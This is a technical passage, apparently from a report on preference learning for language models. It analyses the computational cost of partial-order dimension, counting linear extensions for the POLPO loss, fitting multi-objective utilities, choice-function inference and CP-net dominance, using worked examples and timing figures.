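| Find the fewest utilities that reproduce a partial order | easy to test for two, NP-complete for three or more | number of responses |
| Add up the rankings that fit | #P-complete | number of responses that conflict with each other |
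| Fit several utilities to labels | no guarantee of the best fit | size of the dataset and number of features |
| Extend earlier choices between scored options | can grow exponentially | number of "at least one of these is better" judgements |
| Compare two responses under general rules | PSPACE-complete | number of features in the rules |

An NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. A #P-complete problem requires counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding one. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers expect all three kinds to take exponential time in the worst case. The computations in the second and third rows of the table are still feasible for groups of 8 or 16 responses. The difficulty of fitting the utilities is harder to avoid,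 because the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the group.

### How many utilities does a partial order need?

In the sleeping-tablet example, the helpfulness scores rank the responses A+, A, D, B, C from best to worst, and the caution scores rank them B, D, A+, A, C. One response dominates another exactly when it is higher in both rankings. The dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of rankings that can reproduce it in this way. *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem* (Felsner, Mustață and Pergel, 2015) also gives an equivalent definition, the smallest number of scores per response for which dominance reproduces the order. The dimension here is two, because a single ranking would order every pair, including B and D, which this partial order leaves unranked.

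Some orders need three. Suppose three programs each pass a different one of three tests, and three others each pass a different pair of tests. The program that passes only test 1 is unranked against the one that passes tests 2 and 3, so some ranking must put it higher. That ranking then has this order:

- the programs that pass test 1 and one other test
- the program that passes only test 1
- the program that passes tests 2 and 3
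- the programs that pass only test 2 or only test 3

A ranking that puts "only test 1" above "tests 2 and 3" can't also put "only test 2" above "tests 1 and 3", or "only test 3" above "tests 1 and 2". Each of these three reversals needs its own ranking, so two utilities are not enough.

A program can test in linear time whether two utilities suffice. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the same question is NP-complete for three utilities or any larger fixed number. Felsner and colleagues show that it stays NP-complete for three even when no chain of comparisons contains more than two items. They also report that any fast approximation could probably be off by a factor almost as large as the number of items.

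Finding the minimum number of utilities is rarely necessary for training, because developers usually choose the criteria themselves and a system can use more utilities than the minimum. Eight responses never need more than four utilities, because the dimension of an order on four or more items is at most half the number of items. The problem is an obstacle only if someone wants to discover from a large set of comparisons how many separate values the annotators were weighing.

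### Adding up the rankings that fit

Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the linear extensions of a partial order is #P-complete. Dittmer and Pak (2018), in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets*, showed that this remains true for orders of dimension two. Counting can therefore be hard even when responses are compared only on helpfulness and caution, although a program can easily recognise an order of dimension two.

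Yamashita and colleagues avoid listing the rankings by working with subsets of responses. Once a ranking has placed its first few responses, the chance of completing it correctly depends only on which responses remain. Let H(R) be the chance that the remaining set R comes out in an order that fits every comparison. For the empty set, H is 1. Otherwise,

H(R) = the sum of (wᵢ / total weight of R) × H(R without i), over each i in R that nothing else in R beats.

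For A+, A, B and C with equal weights, the calculation runs from small sets to large ones:

- H({C}) = 1
- H({A, C}) = H({B, C}) = 1/2, because C must come last
- H({A, B, C}) = 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3
- H({A+, A, C}) = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, because A+ must come first
- H({A+, A, B, C}) = 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/8

This is correct, since 3 of the 24 complete rankings fit. The calculation needed only 7 of the 16 subsets, including the empty one. The saving grows quickly with the number of responses:

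| Responses | Subsets | Complete rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10³⁵ |

In the coding experiments, with eight responses per prompt, POLPO's loss took 26 to 203 milliseconds longer per update than GRPO's. This added 0.03% to 0.07% to the training time, most of which is spent on other work such as generating and testing programs. With 16 responses, the overhead was 0.04% to 0.08%. The time per group rose from about 2.4 to 4.4 milliseconds, although 16 responses have 256 times as many subsets as eight. The GPU processes all subsets of the same size together, so at this scale the number of steps probably matters more than the number of subsets. In a stress test with 15 tied responses above one worse response, a full update took 13% longer than with GRPO.

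POLPO's program first splits off any responses that rank above or below all the others, then evaluates every subset of each remaining block. With 16 responses, this took up to 33 MiB of extra memory. If 32 responses formed a single block, the same method would need about 4 TiB, far more than a single GPU has. In the reported training runs, the program skips any group with a block of more than 16 responses.

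A program that visited only the subsets it could reach would often be able to handle 32 responses. Suppose the responses form eight chains of four, each running from best to worst. A ranking must take each chain's members in that order, so each chain has between zero and four members left, and there are at most 5⁸ = 390,625 subsets to consider. Eight is about the width we should expect if 32 responses had independent scores for helpfulness and caution. With 16 chains of two, the maximum rises to 43 million. *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) lists orders of bounded width among those whose linear extensions a program can count in polynomial time.

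Counting is also easy for series-parallel orders, which consist of groups stacked one above another or placed side by side with no comparisons between them. The order on A+, A, B and C has this form because A+ is above A, B isn't compared with either, and C is below all three. B can go before, between or after A+ and A, which gives the three rankings. *Bayesian Inference for Vertex-Series-Parallel Partial Orders* (2023) tested this method on up to 39 items and found it faster and more reliable than a leading general counting program, especially for large orders.

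*Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (Oka, 2026) gives a method for arbitrary orders that takes roughly 1.791ⁿ steps, which answered a question open since 2013. For 32 items, this is about 34 times fewer steps than 2ⁿ, ignoring slower-growing factors. But the method saves work by treating some items as interchangeable, and responses with different scores are not interchangeable in POLPO's loss, so the saving would not carry over directly.

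Random sampling is another option for large orders. According to *Using TPA to count linear extensions* (2010), the number of random bits needed to draw one linear extension at random grows as n³ ln n, and a program can estimate the total number of extensions from many such draws. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) cites the difficulty of exact counting as a reason to choose statistical models that don't require it.

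Developers who want 32 responses per prompt can apply the DPO loss to each ranked pair, of which there are at most 496. They could also keep POLPO's loss by splitting the responses into four groups of eight, but the loss would then omit comparisons between groups, leaving at most 112 of the 496 pairs.

### Fitting several utilities

The loss for the four-label model of Drago and colleagues is not convex, so an optimiser can stop at a local minimum. With two objectives, the model has to infer which response each objective favours in every pair labelled "incomparable", and a local minimum is less accurate than the annotator's true utilities only because of the pairs where the model gets this wrong. These errors can reduce accuracy more when the objectives conflict strongly.

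This leads to an exact method for two objectives. If a program fixes in advance which objective favours which response in every incomparable pair, the problem becomes convex. The program can then try every possibility and keep the best fit. With m incomparable pairs there are 2^m possibilities, but if each utility is a weighted sum of k features, most of them contradict each other. Swapping the two objectives also changes nothing, which halves the work. The number of convex problems left is at most

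C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, k−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Features | 100 incomparable pairs | 1,000 incomparable pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4,951 | 499,501 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

For a fixed number of features, the computation this method requires grows polynomially with the amount of data, but it grows exponentially with the number of features. A language model represents a response with thousands of features, which makes the method infeasible for language models. Starting the optimiser from several random points is a precaution that takes less computation, but it offers no guarantee.

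When annotators cannot compare two responses, they could supply the missing information by marking which one is more helpful. If the objectives conflict on those pairs and the annotator's answers are correct, solving a single convex problem gives utilities that fit the labels at least as well as the annotator's true utilities. This still assumes two objectives and fixed features.

Gaussian processes are limited instead by the number of responses. Exact inference for n responses uses an n × n table of similarities, and factorising the table takes about n³/3 operations. The table takes up 8 MB for 1,000 responses and 80 GB for 100,000. At 100,000 responses, one factorisation needs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and an iterative fit has to repeat the factorisation many times. Exact methods therefore suit studies with up to a few thousand responses. Approximations that summarise the data with m representative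 points reduce the number of operations to about n·m². Benavoli and colleagues also allow the utility to be a neural network, which handles far more data, but a standard network doesn't provide a measure of its own uncertainty.

### Extending earlier choices

For scored responses or gambles, a linear programme can test whether a list of accepted gambles implies another. It checks whether the new gamble lies in the convex cone that De Bock and De Cooman describe. The programme has one unknown per judgement and one constraint per state, and standard software can handle thousands of each.

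Choice functions can require much more computation. *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) studies how to extend earlier choices to new ones without adding assumptions. In its example, a tomato farm does not know whether regulations will let it deliver a foreign order. Each option has one payoff if delivery goes ahead and another if it doesn't. The farm's adviser once chose (−4, 8) over (3, 1), but is now ill, and the farm must choose among (−3, 4), (0, 1) and (4, −3).

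By making this choice, the adviser accepts the difference (−7, 7) and therefore any positive multiple of it. The first new option, (−3, 4), differs from the other two by (−3, 3) and (−7, 7), which are both positive multiples of that difference, so the farm should choose it.

The adviser had also rejected (1, −1) and (−2, 1) when (5, −3) and (3, −2) were available, without deciding between the last two. These rejections tell the farm less:

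- At least one of (4, −2) and (2, −1) is acceptable.
- At least one of (7, −4) and (5, −3) is acceptable.

The direct method considers every way of taking one gamble from each line and rejects a new option only if it loses under every consistent combination. There are four combinations here, but twenty such lines would give more than a million, each with its own linear programmes. Decadt and colleagues therefore first replace the judgements with a shorter equivalent list. In this example, each line shrinks to one gamble, because (4, −2) is twice (2, −1) and anyone who accepts (5, −3) must also accept (7, −4).

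This growth does not occur with single texts, because they cannot be added together or scaled. Suppose an annotator has made consistent judgements of the form "this text is not the best of these", and we want to know whether they imply that something in a set S beats text u. A program can build a ranking from the top without using any text in S. It adds a text only if, for each set from which the annotator rejected that text, the ranking already contains another member of the set. If the program places u, the judgements allow an order in which nothing in S beats u. If no more texts can be added and u is still unplaced, something in S must beat u. The procedure takes little more time than reading the judgements.

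### General rules

Annotators could also state general rules instead of comparing replies one pair at a time. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a set of rules that each hold "other things being equal". For example, a rule for medical replies might be that a reply that gives a dose is better with a warning than without one. If replies have ten yes-or-no features, including these two, this rule alone ranks 256 pairs, one for each combination of the other eight features.

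*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner whose preferences for food and wine depend on each other. Given red wine, the diner prefers meat, and given white wine, fish. Given meat, the diner prefers red wine, and given fish, white wine. Starting from fish with red wine, the diner can improve the meal by changing either the food or the wine, so both matching meals are preferred to this one. No series of improvements leads from one matching meal to the other, so they are unranked. If the diner instead wanted the food to match the wine but the wine to contrast with the food, a series of improvements would lead through all four possible meals and back to the first.

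In a CP-net, one option dominates another if a series of changes, each improving a single feature, leads from the second to the first. The series can be very long, because improving one feature may make it worthwhile to change another one back. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that testing dominance and checking consistency (that no option dominates itself) are both PSPACE-complete in general. Their proof turns planning problems into CP-nets, with each rule acting as a possible step in a plan. A CP-net whose feature dependencies contain no cycles is always consistent, and some of these nets also allow fast dominance tests.

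Small sets of rules are manageable even when their dependencies are circular. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of reply and 20 give about a million, so a program can search them all. Fifty features give about 10¹⁵, which is far too many to search.

### The running cost of a scalar reward model

Ranking responses with a scalar reward model takes one pass through a large neural network for each response, and then sorting the scores takes almost no time. A model that outputs several utilities also needs only one pass per response, and comparing the short lists of numbers adds very little computation.

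Comparing every pair of 100 candidates takes 4,950 passes with a model that reads two responses together, but only 100 with a model that reads each response separately. Keeping a list of undominated candidates reduces the number of passes if most responses are clearly worse than some other. The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model avoids the extra passes because it computes utilities for each response separately and predicts the label for a pair from those utilities.
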